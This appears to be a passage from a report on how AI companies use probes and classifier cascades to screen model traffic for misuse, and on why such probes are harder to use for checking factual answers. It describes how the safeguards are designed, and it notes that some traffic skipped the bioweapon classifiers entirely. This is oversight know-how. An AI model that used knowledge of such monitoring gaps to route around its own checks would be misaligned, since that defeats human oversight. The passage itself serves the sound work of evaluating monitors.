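Some of the evidence for later models is second-hand. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the cyber safeguards for Claude Opus 5 matched those of Claude Fable 5, except for a change in how they treat vulnerabilities in source code. The security vendor NeuralTrust describes the Opus 5 safeguards as a probe that screens all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language-model classifier. The blogger onyxdigital describes them the same way in *It was in the system card*. NeuralTrust compares the design with its own kind of product, so it has a commercial interest in the approach.

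According to NeuralTrust, Opus 5 now lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks them from looking in compiled programs, a task attackers are more likely to need. Vetted users can have blocks lifted. Anthropic made the same exception for source code in Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Moving a threshold alone probably couldn't produce this change, because it would let through more requests of every kind. The developer has to change which requests count as harmful, then check the classifiers against the new labels.

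Other companies use similar cascades, though not necessarily with probes. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system that first uses a fast classifier to check whether content concerns biology, then runs a more compute-intensive check only when needed.

A well-chosen threshold also has no effect on traffic that bypasses the classifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with these blocking classifiers in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. The classifiers may not have been probes, but the same gap could occur with any monitor. Logs should therefore show how many requests received no score, as well as how many scored above the threshold.

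### Using probes for factual answers

None of these deployments uses a probe to decide whether to give a factual answer, and their low compute use would be hard to match in a system that did. Anthropic's probe escalated only 5.5% of traffic because nearly all of it was harmless. In the running example, 30% of the answers are wrong, so even a perfect probe would have to escalate 300 of every 1,000 answers to catch every error. Escalating the bottom three bands sends 450 to the second stage, about eight times Anthropic's share, and still misses 34 errors.

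Checking facts is also harder for the second stage than identifying harmful requests. A small language model can often recognise a request for help with a weapon from the text alone, but it may be unable to tell whether a bridge opened in 1924, especially if the larger model got the date wrong. A second stage that checks facts usually needs retrieved documents, a stronger model or a person, all of which cost more than one short classification.

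A correctness probe also needs new labels after a model update, which a misuse probe usually doesn't.

The factual probes described in earlier sections are research demonstrations, and Obeso and colleagues judged their own impractical for real-world use.

Companies that make products for medicine, law or customer service may use such probes without publishing the details. A vendor's claim that a probe makes its answers more accurate is hard to interpret unless the vendor also reports coverage. In the running example, a vendor could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy by answering only in the top score band, but the product would withhold 70% of its answers, including 58% of the correct ones.

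Public evidence for a factual probe in production would need to include at least:

- the share of live questions the system answered, hedged, escalated or withheld
- the error rate in a random sample of released answers, with a clear definition of an error
- the share of correct answers withheld, estimated from graded samples of both released and withheld answers
- the same results for a simpler score, such as token probabilities, at the same coverage
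- whether the system acted on the scores or only logged them.

A randomised trial would be stronger evidence still. The company could apply the probe's threshold for half its users and log the scores without acting on them for the other half, then compare how many wrong answers each group relied on and how many questions each had to take elsewhere. The second group would still receive the answers that the threshold would have withheld, so graders could check those answers without running the model again.
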